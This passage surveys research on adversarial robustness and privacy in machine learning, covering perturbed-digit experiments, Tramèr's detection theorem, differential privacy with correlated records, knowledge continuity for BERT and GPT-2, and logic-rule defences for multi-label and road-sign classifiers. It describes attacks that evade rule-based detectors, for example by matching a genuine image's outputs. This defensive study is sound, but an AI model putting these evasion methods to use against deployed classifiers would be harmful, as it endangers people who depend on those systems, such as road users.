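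To test whether the trade-off matters in practice, Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits, the only images on which networks could then resist large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for a similar digit of a different class, shifted and rotated it to match, and copied as much of the difference into the original as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

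When the number of altered pixels was limited, the program succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits, changing about 26 pixels on average. An ordinary network gave the same answer as people on 80% of these 55 digits. Five networks built to be robust did so on only 27% to 58%, although not all were designed for this type of change.

One certified defence came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 50 digits edited by hand within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the edits had turned many of the digits into different digits, and the network still gave its original answers.

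A change of 0.4 is about 102 brightness levels, almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Smaller budgets should cause less trouble, but they do not remove it entirely. Bartoldson and colleagues had people look at the attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network. The researchers estimated that, even at 8 levels, about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. The test was small, but it suggests that part of the gap between 75% and 100% in the table is due to flaws in the benchmark.

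Tramèr and colleagues also tried a remedy that uses prior knowledge. A digit remains the same digit when it is slightly rotated or moved, so they added such variations during training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network. The added variations taught the networks about one kind of harmless change, but not which other changes mattered.

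A network can also resist small changes and still draw the boundaries between categories in the wrong places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree confidently. One might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The majority judgement of other people predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, while the four classifiers did so 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

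The average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with a person's choice each time. None of the four classifiers did clearly better than the rest, which is more informative. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Generic training against small changes had not taught these networks to apply labels such as "lion" the way people do.

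### Why rejecting suspicious inputs is not much easier

A defence can also reject an input instead of classifying it. It then has to detect that something is wrong with an image but does not have to find the correct label. Systems that reject an input when their outputs break a logical rule work this way. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detection's advantage over classification is at most a factor of two in distance if computing time is unlimited, although many researchers have considered detection the easier task.

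Tramèr starts with a detector that labels an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The classifier built from it withstands changes up to ε/2 without rejecting anything. It first runs the detector and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

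The reason this works is easiest to see in an "image" with only one brightness value. Suppose the original is a dog with value 100 and the detector is robust up to a distance of 8. An attacker changes the value to 104, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 100 to 108. It must find an accepted value, because the detector accepts the original at 100. Any other accepted value it finds is within 8 of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier answers "dog".

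The same argument works for real images and for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. But the search through all nearby images is usually far too slow to carry out. The construction is useful mainly for checking whether a claim about a detector is plausible. (A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a slow detector that is robust at ε.)

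Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported accuracy of 75% against changes of ℓ2 length 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

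Certified results fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% against perturbations up to half that size.

The theorem still applies when a detector uses domain knowledge, because it sets no conditions on how the detector works. If a system withstands changes of 8 levels on 90% of images by rejecting those that break rules about fur or road signs, then a slow classifier built from it withstands changes of 4 levels on 90% of images. Designers who report the detection result should therefore be prepared to defend the classification result it implies.

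Knowledge may, however, make such a result more plausible. Tramèr doubts the detectors because current evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing time, and the construction adds only computing time. Rules supplied by people contain information that the training data may lack, so a detector with these rules could outperform one that relies on statistics from the same images. If so, the knowledge should also improve classification, and the option to reject should add little.

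The theorem does not cover attacks whose measure of size violates the triangle inequality. One example is a sticker on a road sign, measured as a block of adjoining pixels, because two small stickers in opposite corners do not make one sticker of twice the size. For such attacks, the theorem leaves open whether detection is much easier than classification.

### Privacy when records are related

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record, regardless of where the records came from, so it appears to need no facts about the application. In papers from 2011 and 2012, Kifer and Machanavajjhala disputed the claim that differential privacy therefore requires no assumptions about the data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) discusses these papers.

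Suppose a town publishes the number of residents with a contagious disease after adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2. One record changes the count by at most one, so the publication is differentially private with ε = 0.5. An observer knows how many residents other than Ann are ill, and Ann is equally likely to be ill or healthy. To work out whether she is ill, the observer has to decide whether the noise was added to that number or to one more, and will be right about 61% of the time.

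Now suppose Ann lives in a household of ten, and either all of them catch the disease or none does. The observer knows the number of cases outside the household and has to work out whether the true total is that number or ten more. With the same noise, the observer is right about 96% of the time. The publication still satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.5, but it has revealed Ann's diagnosis.

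The no-free-lunch theorem of Kifer and Machanavajjhala generalises this problem. Suppose a publication is useful enough for readers to distinguish reliably between at least two possible datasets. If the real data are equally likely to be either one, and a secret has a different value in each, readers can only guess the secret at chance before publication but can infer it reliably afterwards. So no useful publication can protect every secret for every possible source of data.

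*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that differential privacy limits what a publication reveals about each record if the records are independent. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) adds that a differentially private publication can leak a large amount about individual records when the records depend on one another.

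A stricter condition, free-lunch privacy, protects data from any source. It requires every possible output to be almost equally likely for any two datasets, not just for two that differ in one record. A town with no cases and a town where everyone is ill would then have to publish much the same figures, so the figures would be useless.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's alternative, the Pufferfish framework, asks experts to state the assumptions. The experts list the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and the plausible sources of the data. A publication procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every output w, every listed pair s and s′, and every plausible source θ under which both are possible,

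Pr(M(D) = w | s, θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D) = w | s′, θ),

and the same holds with s and s′ exchanged.

For the town, each person would have two secrets, such as "Ann is ill" and "Ann is healthy". In one plausible source, households of up to ten would fall ill together. Whether Ann is ill can then change the count by up to ten, so the noise needs a scale of 20 instead of 2. The observer's guess is again right only 61% of the time, but the typical error in the published count grows from about 3 to about 28. That hardly matters if thousands are ill, but it makes the count useless if there are 30 cases.

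Domain knowledge can change the privacy guarantee itself. For example, epidemiologists may believe that a disease spreads within households and choose the noise accordingly, which a generic method would not do. But if they are wrong and the disease spreads through whole streets, that noise is too weak. According to *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020), the noise must protect people without destroying the value of the data, and the right amount depends on how the records are related.

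Defenders of differential privacy reply that the critics expect a different guarantee from the one it gives. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* distinguishes between what an observer learns about a person and what that person's record causes. If Ann had withheld her record, the household would have contributed nine cases instead of ten, and the observer would have been almost as sure that she was ill because of her relatives' records. Differential privacy guarantees that her own record will have little effect on what the town publishes, however the records are related.

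Differential privacy works well for someone deciding whether to let a hospital use an existing record. Its protection is less complete if joining would also change other people's records, for example if a patient would persuade her family to enrol. Removing her record from the finished dataset is then not the same as her never having taken part. Whether differential privacy is enough therefore depends on which effects of taking part people want protection from.

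The issue also arises when training a network. Yeom and colleagues prove a bound on membership inference for records drawn independently, but a collection of photographs may contain 20 of the same person. If the differential privacy guarantee for each photograph has ε = 0.1, the guarantee for all 20 together has ε = 2, and their presence can make an outcome up to 7.4 times as likely, compared with 1.1 times for a single photograph. Trainers can avoid this by treating all of a person's photographs as one record and adding noise accordingly, but they have to know which photographs show the same person.

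### Guarantees that carry over between applications

Generic guarantees still have value. Randomised smoothing works with any underlying classifier, whatever the images show, and its proof remains valid against an attacker who knows everything about the defence. Even if no single perturbation budget is right for every image, some budgets are small enough that almost no image changes its meaning within them, and a proof for those budgets is useful in many applications. Differential privacy limits the effect of a record whether it describes a patient, a purchase or a face.

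Smoothing guarantees depend on a suitable way to describe the threat. Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance make sense for images because pixel values can change gradually, but words cannot change this way. Sun and colleagues note that attempts to extend smoothing to language give guarantees that depend strongly on the type of change, such as which words an attacker may replace.

Their own proposal, knowledge continuity, tries to avoid choosing a distance between inputs. Despite the name, it uses no domain knowledge. The "knowledge" is the network's own idea of which inputs resemble each other, as measured by the distance d between their representations in one of its layers. For an example with error L, they calculate the average over other examples, with errors L′, of

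|L − L′| / d.

The result is high if the network does well on one input and badly on another that it represents in nearly the same way. A network is knowledge continuous if this result, averaged over all examples, stays below some limit K.

Sun and colleagues prove that this limits how often the error can change sharply over a short distance. In the simplest case, if an example is within distance r of a reference example, the probability that their errors differ by more than h is at most K·r/h. With K = 0.2, r = 0.1 and h = 0.5, this bound is 4%. The result applies to text as well as images, because distances can be measured between representations of either.

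This guarantee is much weaker than the one smoothing provides, because the 4% refers to examples drawn from ordinary data, whereas an attacker can look for the exceptions. The distance is also hard to interpret, since replacing one word may move a representation a long way, and many nearby points may not correspond to any sentence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate may not be directly informative for text, and that it does not cover attacks unlike the data on which it is based.

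It looks more promising as a training method. In tests on film reviews, adding a penalty for high values of the average during training raised GPT-2's accuracy under an existing attack, TextFooler, from 63.9% to 87.8%, and that of a smaller model, BERT, from 47.9% to 75.1%. Both models were also slightly more accurate when not under attack. TextFooler was not designed to defeat the penalty, so the improvement may not hold against an attack that is.

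Knowledge continuity does not depend on the domain because it measures the similarity of inputs by the network's own representations. If the network represents "I am happy" and "I am sad" as close together in an emotion task, the penalty can push them apart, but only because their labels in the training data differ. The penalty adds no information about which differences matter beyond what the training data contain.

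### Impossible and merely unachieved

The theorems rule out less than the phrase "limited in principle" suggests, but they also apply to defences that use domain knowledge. Experts cannot write down a perfect distance between images without also solving the classification task. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to Pufferfish, which protects only the secrets and data sources that experts list. Domain knowledge can, however, reduce the problem to a solvable one by identifying harmless changes or likely relationships between records.

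For robustness, most of the shortfall has no such proof behind it. These results don't rule out a generic method raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to about 90%, where the changed images themselves become a problem. The forecast that this would take an impractical amount of computing assumes that training methods change little. Tramèr points out that people usually take human perception as proof that a robust classifier can exist. It is still unclear how much of human robustness comes from knowing what lions and road signs are, and how much from a visual system that would work equally well on unfamiliar objects.

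The case for domain knowledge is stronger in privacy, at least if the aim is to limit what others can learn about a person. That requires some assumption about how records are related, even if a generic method leaves it unstated. If the aim is only to limit the effect of a person's own record, differential privacy does this without domain knowledge, though it often reduces accuracy considerably.

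## Logical rules as a training penalty and a consistency check

If a network labels a photograph "cat" but not "animal", it has made a mistake that can be detected without seeing the photograph. In *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) used this idea to defend networks that can give an image several labels at once. They used the same logical rules as a penalty during training and then as a check that rejects inputs whose labels contradict each other. The journal version, *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, gives exact figures for several attacks.

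### How a rule becomes a number

The network has a separate output between 0 and 1 for each label. Nothing in its design links these outputs, so it can assign both "cat" and "vehicle" to the same input, or no label at all.

To measure how badly the outputs break a rule, Melacci and colleagues replace the Łukasiewicz conversion with one based on the product t-norm. (A t-norm extends the logical "and" to degrees of truth.) The product t-norm multiplies the two values, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. Only a cat that is not an animal breaks the rule that every cat is an animal, so the violation is

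v = cat × (1 − animal).

Scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal" give a penalty of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Scores of 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The Łukasiewicz conversion would give 0.7 and 0, so training with it would not change the second pair, while the product version would still raise the "animal" score slightly.

Longer rules work the same way. The rule "anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird" has the violation fly × eggs × (1 − bird). A rule that every image must have at least one of four labels fails when all four are absent, so its violation is the product of the four values of 1 − label. If each label scores 0.1, the violation is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

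The constraint loss φ(x) of an image x is the sum of its violations, each multiplied by a weight for the importance of the rule. Training then minimises

(error on the known labels) + λ × (average of φ over the training images),

where λ sets how much the rules count. The second term needs no labels, so the network can also learn from images that nobody has labelled. If every training image had a complete set of labels, the rules would add nothing at this stage, because the labels would already obey them.

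When the network is in use, it computes φ for each new image and rejects the image if φ exceeds a threshold τ. Melacci and colleagues set τ so that the network rejects about 10% of unaltered images held back from training. If the cat rule were the only one and τ were 0.3, the network would reject an image with the first pair of scores and accept one with the second. An attacker who wants the network to label a motorbike "cat" therefore also has to raise the score for "animal". An attacker who only suppresses the correct labels may leave the image with no labels, which breaks the rule that it must have at least one.

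### Tests on three image collections

ANIMALS has 33 labels, seven for species and the rest for attributes such as hooves or black stripes. Its rules come from a 1986 textbook on the programming language Lisp. The classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 groups, and its rules only assign each class to its group. PASCAL-Part labels 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part. One of its rules is that an image of a motorbike must also show a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle.

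Only 30% of the training images had labels. On those images, 90% of the individual labels were missing in ANIMALS, 70% in PASCAL-Part and none in CIFAR-100, so for ANIMALS the network was trained on about 3% of the possible labels. Training on the rules slightly improved results on unaltered images. In the versions of the network with more retrained layers, accuracy on the main classes rose from 98.5% to 99.1% on ANIMALS and from 60.5% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. On PASCAL-Part, the F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, rose from 70.4% to 75.0% for objects.

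The table shows the percentage of images counted as correct for these networks under attack. The black-box attack relies on a substitute network and does not use the rules, while the white-box attack uses them.

| Images | Defence | Unaltered | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | None | 98.6 | 51.2 | 25.6 |
| ANIMALS | Training on rules | 99.1 | 76.7 | 31.7 |
| ANIMALS | Rejection | 92.7 | 88.9 | 39.3 |
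| ANIMALS | Both | 93.2 | 98.3 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 59.4 | 48.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Training on rules | 60.0 | 51.6 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rejection | 57.4 | 55.1 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 56.7 | 60.2 | 37.6 |

With both defences, the ANIMALS network scored higher under the black-box attack than on unaltered images, because rejecting an attacked image counts as correct while rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error. A network that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. This scoring may be reasonable if a person examines the rejected images, but it is less reasonable for a car that has to read a road sign, since an attacker who makes the car reject the sign has already done harm.

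The perturbation budgets were also small. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100, whereas RobustBench uses 0.5 for CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size as those in CIFAR-100.

*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* compares its two rule-based defences with neural rejection, a generic detector that rejects images whose representations are far from those of the training images. On CIFAR-100, neural rejection scored 58.0% under the black-box attack and 36.5% under the white-box attack, only one or two points below the two rule-based defences combined, and it did better on unaltered images (59.7%). On ANIMALS, the rules had a clearer advantage under the white-box attack, scoring 60.7% to neural rejection's 37.3%. But when only the last layer of the ANIMALS network was retrained, neural rejection did better under one strong attack, scoring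 58.5% to the rules' 47.8% at most.

The rules did not have to be complete or entirely correct. Rejection still helped against black-box attacks on ANIMALS when the researchers removed every rule about mammals and birds, though less than with the full set. It also helped when they altered four rules or added four false ones. The most damaging errors made a rule's conclusion less specific, for example by stating that an animal with a zebra's attributes is a zebra or a tiger.

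### Why the CIFAR-100 hierarchy helped less

To satisfy the CIFAR-100 rules, an attacker who turns a dolphin into a shark must also turn "aquatic mammal" into "fish". This often took no extra effort. In the fooled images that Melacci and colleagues inspected, the network frequently predicted a wrong class together with that class's group, probably because whatever makes an image look like a shark to the network also makes it look like a fish. The ANIMALS rules, by contrast, connect a species to several attributes, and an attack on the species can easily leave some of the old attributes in place.

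Melacci and colleagues call the outputs "strongly paired" if the constraint loss is about the same on the training images as on inputs scattered around them. No loss threshold could then separate ordinary images from altered ones, however sensible the rules are. Detection requires the network's outputs to satisfy the rules on ordinary images and violate them elsewhere.

This is why the method enforces the rules only softly. The penalty applies to the training images, and the network can still break the rules on other inputs. A designer could enforce the cat rule perfectly by replacing the "animal" score with the larger of the "animal" and "cat" scores. The violation could then never exceed 0.25, but any image altered to look like a cat would also gain the label "animal", so the check could no longer detect it by a broken cat rule.

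Training on the rules could therefore weaken the check by teaching the network to obey them on altered images too. This did not happen on ANIMALS, where the two defences worked best together. On PASCAL-Part, rejection worked better in networks trained without the rules. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts of objects, which introduced errors into the training.

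### An attack that also satisfies the rules

A white-box attacker can add the constraint loss to the attack. Within the budget, the attack of Melacci and colleagues looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

z(true) − z(wrong) + α × φ(x′).

z(true) and z(wrong) are the network's raw scores for a correct and an incorrect label. The first two terms make the network replace the correct label with the wrong one, and the third keeps the labels consistent with the rules. Setting α to zero gives an attack that ignores the rules. The attack also caps the raw scores so that the optimization can shift from making the mistake more confident to satisfying the rules.

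In one example, both versions of the attack changed the network's label for an image from albatross to ostrich. The version without the third term pushed φ above the threshold, so the network rejected the image. With the third term, φ rose at first as the label changed, then fell back below the threshold, so the network accepted the altered image, which looked practically unchanged.

The ANIMALS rules make the attacker's task easier than it might be. Under one rule, a bird that is a good flier is an albatross. If the altered image scores 0.95 for "bird", 0.9 for "good flier" and 0.05 for "albatross", the violation is about 0.81. Lowering "good flier" to 0.1 reduces it to 0.09. The attacker doesn't have to give the image the attributes of an ostrich, because no rule requires an ostrich to be a bird or have long legs. Apart from the rule requiring exactly one species, each species appears only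 in the conclusion of a rule. Melacci and colleagues point out that a network can satisfy "if" rules trivially by predicting that their conditions are false, and they advise giving more weight to rules that require a label to be present. Adding rules in the other direction, such as "every ostrich is a bird", would also make the attacker's task harder.

Against this attack, the two defences together scored 60.7% on ANIMALS, compared with 25.6% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-100 they scored 37.6%, compared with 29.0%. The defences therefore kept some of their benefit against an attacker who knew the rules, at least within these small budgets. The attack always evades detection if its budget is large enough.

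Even these figures may be too favourable. The journal version also includes APGD-CE, a standard attack that ignores the rules but searches more effectively, using several restarts and an adaptive step size. On the ANIMALS network with only its last layer retrained, APGD-CE reduced the score of the two defences to 47.8%, while the attack designed to satisfy the rules reduced it only to 56.8%. An attack that takes the rules into account should do at least as well as one that ignores them, so the rule-aware attack probably did not find the most effective changes. Adding the constraint loss to APGD-CE would be a stronger test.

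*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood, 2022) supports the same concern with different networks. Simple attacks on multi-label networks broke known relationships between labels, so a consistency check could detect them. An attack designed to respect the label hierarchy still succeeded, and its false labels were consistent with one another.

### Whether the rules have to stay secret

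Melacci and colleagues state that their defence works best when the attacker doesn't know the rules, but they leave open how hard the rules would be to infer. It would have been easy in their own tests, where one set of rules was in a textbook and another followed from the published groups of CIFAR-100. A bank's internal rules about suspicious transactions might be harder to guess.

The results also suggest that keeping the network secret mattered more than keeping the rules secret. The ANIMALS network that scored 60.7% against the rule-aware attack did better against APGD-CE, which ignores the rules. It scored 82.2% when the attacker had only a substitute network and 66.6% when the attacker had the network itself. Access to the network lowered the score by about 16 points, and switching to the rule-aware attack lowered it by only about six more. The second comparison is rough because the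 two attacks search differently.

An attacker may not need to know the rules, because the constraint loss is computed only from the network's outputs. Suppose the attacker records all 33 outputs for a genuine photograph of an ostrich, then alters the albatross image until its outputs match. The two images then have the same constraint loss whatever the rules are, so the altered image passes the check if the ostrich photograph does, which it usually will.

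Changing 33 outputs is harder than changing one, so the attacker may need a larger budget. The attack is harder still if the network outputs only the species and hides the attributes, as the journal version proposes for some applications. The attacker would then have to train a substitute with its own attribute outputs and hope that images altered to fool it also fool the original network. However, keeping the rules themselves secret is a poor defense to rely on.

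### Training on rules without rejecting inputs

Other methods use rules only in training. Semantic loss, introduced in 2018, treats each output as a probability and computes the probability that the rule holds if each label is drawn independently. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Under the rule that every cat is an animal, scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal" satisfy the rule with probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, so the loss is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. For scores of 0.9 and 0.95, it is about 0.05. Semantic loss uses the same terms as the product t-norm, but it grows without limit as the probability of a violation approaches 1.

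DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), from 2019, turns comparisons into losses. If the cat rule is written as "cat ≤ animal", its loss is the amount by which the "cat" score exceeds the "animal" score, or zero if it doesn't. DL2 also differs in that, according to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), it searches for the permitted input that breaks the rule most and trains the network on that input. This resembles adversarial training, but the extra loss can come from any logical constraint and need not aim at the correct label, as *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

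Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested how reliably networks trained this way follow their rules. One rule is that a network shouldn't confuse clothing with footwear. Another is that a photograph of a die with three visible faces must show exactly one face from each opposite pair. For each network, they first searched for violations with the logic they had used to train it, then with their own logic, QLL. Finally, they used a verification program to look for a proof that no permitted change could break the rule. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the rule held.

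| Rule | Trained with | Attack using the training logic | Attack using QLL | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | No rule | – | 35.8 | 19.0 |
| Clothing and footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 |
| Clothing and footwear | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 |
| Opposite faces of a die | No rule | – | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| Opposite faces of a die | DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| Opposite faces of a die | Product t-norm | 92.2 | 30.9 | 3.4 |
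| Opposite faces of a die | QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 |

With the product t-norm, the dice network seemed to obey its rule on 92.2% of the images, but a better attack reduced this to 30.9%, not much above the network trained without the rule. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that the training logic makes a poor guide for an attacker because its loss becomes flat once the rule is satisfied, leaving no direction in which to search for a violation. QLL uses smooth versions of "and" and "or" on scores with no upper or lower limit, so its loss keeps changing. (The problem does not carry over directly to the attack of Melacci and colleagues, which uses the loss to remove violations instead of finding them.)

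The clothing result is more encouraging because it includes a proof for 87.2% of the images tested, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 87.4% to 85.2%. But the networks were tiny so that the proofs would be feasible, and the dice test had only 68 images. A network can also satisfy the clothing rule and still misclassify images, for example by labeling every sneaker a sandal.

A related approach builds the rules into a program that computes the final answer from the network's outputs. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems with full access to both the network and the program. The program made the system more robust on arithmetic with handwritten digits, made little difference on CIFAR-10, and made it less robust on leaves and spoken words.

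In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) use rules to choose the attacks for adversarial training. They attach simple detectors for colours, shapes and symbols to a trained network, then alter images to break rules such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". On German road signs, this training made all five network designs tested far more robust to a standard attack, but none did better than with ordinary adversarial training. For one design, the F1 score under attack was 0.69 with the rule-based method and 0.87 with the ordinary one.

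The rules helped more against a planted shortcut. When each class of sign had its own small coloured rectangle in the training images, three of the five networks did slightly better on the original test images after rule-based training than after ordinary adversarial training, and the other two did equally well after either.

Their work also gives two reasons to be careful about using consistency to measure safety. Running their attack in reverse produced altered images that satisfied more of the rules than the original photographs, so a low constraint loss doesn't show that an image hasn't been tampered with. Networks that relied on the coloured rectangles could also score well on the rules, because the detectors never found the red or the octagon and so the rule about stop signs never applied.

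## Combining several detectors through logical rules

A consistency check can detect that the labels "stop sign" and "no octagon" contradict each other, but not which one is wrong, so it can only reject the image. In the system of Melacci and colleagues, one network also produces every label, so a single change to an image can more easily alter several labels at once. Gürel and colleagues address both problems with their Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP), which adds separately trained detectors to a main classifier and uses rules to find the answer that best fits all of their outputs.

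### How KEMLP reaches an answer

KEMLP uses two kinds of auxiliary detectors. One kind looks for a feature that is sufficient to identify a class, and the other looks for a feature that is necessary for it. For stop signs, an octagonal shape is both, because every stop sign is octagonal and no other sign in the tests is. Gürel and colleagues still trained a separate detector for each purpose, because different mistakes matter. They trained the "sufficient" detectors mainly to avoid false alarms, which can make the system report a stop sign where there is none. They trained the "necessary" detectors mainly to avoid failing to detect an octagon, which can make the system miss a real stop sign.

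For each possible answer o, KEMLP computes the score

exp( b + w₀·[o agrees with the main classifier] + Σ wᵢ·[dᵢ ⇒ o] + Σ wⱼ·[o ⇒ dⱼ] ),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the outputs of the sufficient and necessary detectors. Each bracket, called a factor, equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The weights w determine how much each factor counts, and b allows for some answers being more common than others. Dividing each score by the total over all answers gives a probability, and KEMLP returns the most probable answer.

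Suppose an attacker alters a speed-limit sign so that the main classifier labels it a stop sign, while both octagon detectors correctly find no octagon. Suppose also that the main classifier has weight 2, each octagon rule has weight 3, and b is zero. The answer "stop" scores 2 for agreeing with the main classifier and 3 for satisfying "octagon implies stop", which holds because there is no octagon. It breaks "stop implies octagon", so its total is 5. The answer "not stop" disagrees with the main classifier but satisfies both rules, so its total is 6. The probability of "stop" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁶), or about 0.27, so the system corrects the mistake. In the full system, a detector that reads the digits "50" also adds weight to the right speed limit.

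The other rule, that an octagon implies a stop sign, matters when stickers on a real stop sign make the main classifier miss it. If the octagon detectors still find the shape, "stop" scores 6 and "not stop" scores 5, because "not stop" breaks this rule.

The rules can also raise the probability assigned to a wrong answer. If the attacker's change to the speed-limit sign also fools both octagon detectors, "stop" scores 8 and "not stop" scores 3. The wrong answer then gets a probability of over 99%, compared with 88% from the main classifier alone.

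The system learns its weights from examples by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the correct answers most probable. Ordinary examples would give the main classifier nearly all the weight, because it is almost always right about them. Gürel and colleagues therefore imitate attacks by flipping the main classifier's output at random in some of the training examples. The share they flip reflects how often the designer expects the main classifier to be under attack.

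### A bound that assumes independent errors

Gürel and colleagues prove that enough imperfect detectors can make the system almost always right. In the simplest version of their result, there are n detectors of each kind, 2n in total. Each sufficient detector finds its feature in a share α of stop signs and, wrongly, in a share ε of other signs. The necessary detectors mirror this: each reports its feature missing in a share α of other signs and, wrongly, in a share ε of stop signs. These shares are the same for ordinary and attacked images. The main classifier is right about every ordinary image and wrong about every attacked one, and the two kinds of image are equally common. The stated bound is

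accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, this gives about 0.78 for n = 3 and 0.99 for n = 10.

In this simple case, the system takes a vote. When the image shows a stop sign, the sufficient detectors that find their feature vote for "stop", and the necessary detectors that don't find theirs vote against it. On average, there are αn votes for and εn against. With n = 10, that is eight for and three against, so "stop" loses only if chance reverses a five-vote lead.

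The proof seems to contain a slip, since it accounts for random variation in only n votes when there are 2n. Correcting this halves the exponent and lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 0.53 for n = 3 and 0.92 for n = 10. This makes little practical difference, because calculating the accuracy directly, with ties settled by a coin toss, gives about 0.90 for n = 3 and 0.99 for n = 10.

The assumption of independence matters much more. The result requires that, given the true label and whether the image is under attack, one detector's mistake doesn't change the probability that another makes one. Suppose that for 20% of stop signs the attacker can find a change that makes all ten sufficient detectors miss their features at once, and that they all work on the rest. Each detector still finds its feature in 80% of stop signs, so α hasn't changed. But the system gets nearly all of that 20% wrong,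 so its accuracy on stop signs is about 80% instead of 99%. Adding more detectors with the same weakness would not help. If the necessary detectors also made all their mistakes together, the 20 detectors would be no more accurate than two, one of each kind, at about 75%.

Ten detectors are unlikely to all fail on the same image by chance, but an attacker who has seen the image can search for a change that affects them all. The independence assumption is therefore hardest to justify for the attacked images that the bound is supposed to cover.

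The bound is also of little use for judging the system that Gürel and colleagues tested, which had only one rule of each kind for each type of sign. With n = 1 and the same α and ε, even the uncorrected formula guarantees an accuracy of just 0.39. If a system with so few rules works well, it must be because its detectors are good and hard to fool rather than numerous.

### Tests on road signs

The tests used 12 types of German road sign, with 14,880 images for training and 3,888 for testing. The full collection has 43 types, but writing rules and building detectors for all of them would have taken much more work. The system had 19 networks: the main classifier, 14 detectors for the shape and colour of the border, and four for the contents, such as arrows and digits.

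The detectors receive different input from the main classifier. GrabCut, an older image-processing method that uses no neural network, first separates the sign from its background. The border detectors then receive only the border pixels, and the content detectors receive only an outline of what is inside. In Gürel and colleagues' examples, these steps still extract the border and contents correctly from attacked images. This gives some reason to expect that the detectors and the main classifier will fail on different images, though several of the detectors rely on the same GrabCut step.

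The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the detectors and rules. In the two middle columns, the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. In the first of these, the attacker has full access to the main classifier but ignores the rest of the system. In the second, the attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the whole system and attacks that. The last column shows results for stop signs with stickers.

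| Main classifier | Rules | Unaltered | Attack on main classifier | Attack on imitation of whole system | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 99.4 | 43.1 | 60.5 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 98.3 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 87.5 |
| Adversarially trained | No | 93.7 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 37.5 |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 96.8 | 81.6 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| Trained on covered patches | No | 97.4 | 28.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 |
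| Trained on covered patches | Yes | 97.5 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 100.0 |

The most striking improvement is on the signs with stickers, where accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%. But this test had only 40 stop signs, so the system went from two correct answers to 35, and the researchers added the stickers digitally instead of photographing real ones. A generic method that uses no rules did slightly better, with 36 correct answers. It trains the network on images in which an attacker controls a small rectangular patch.

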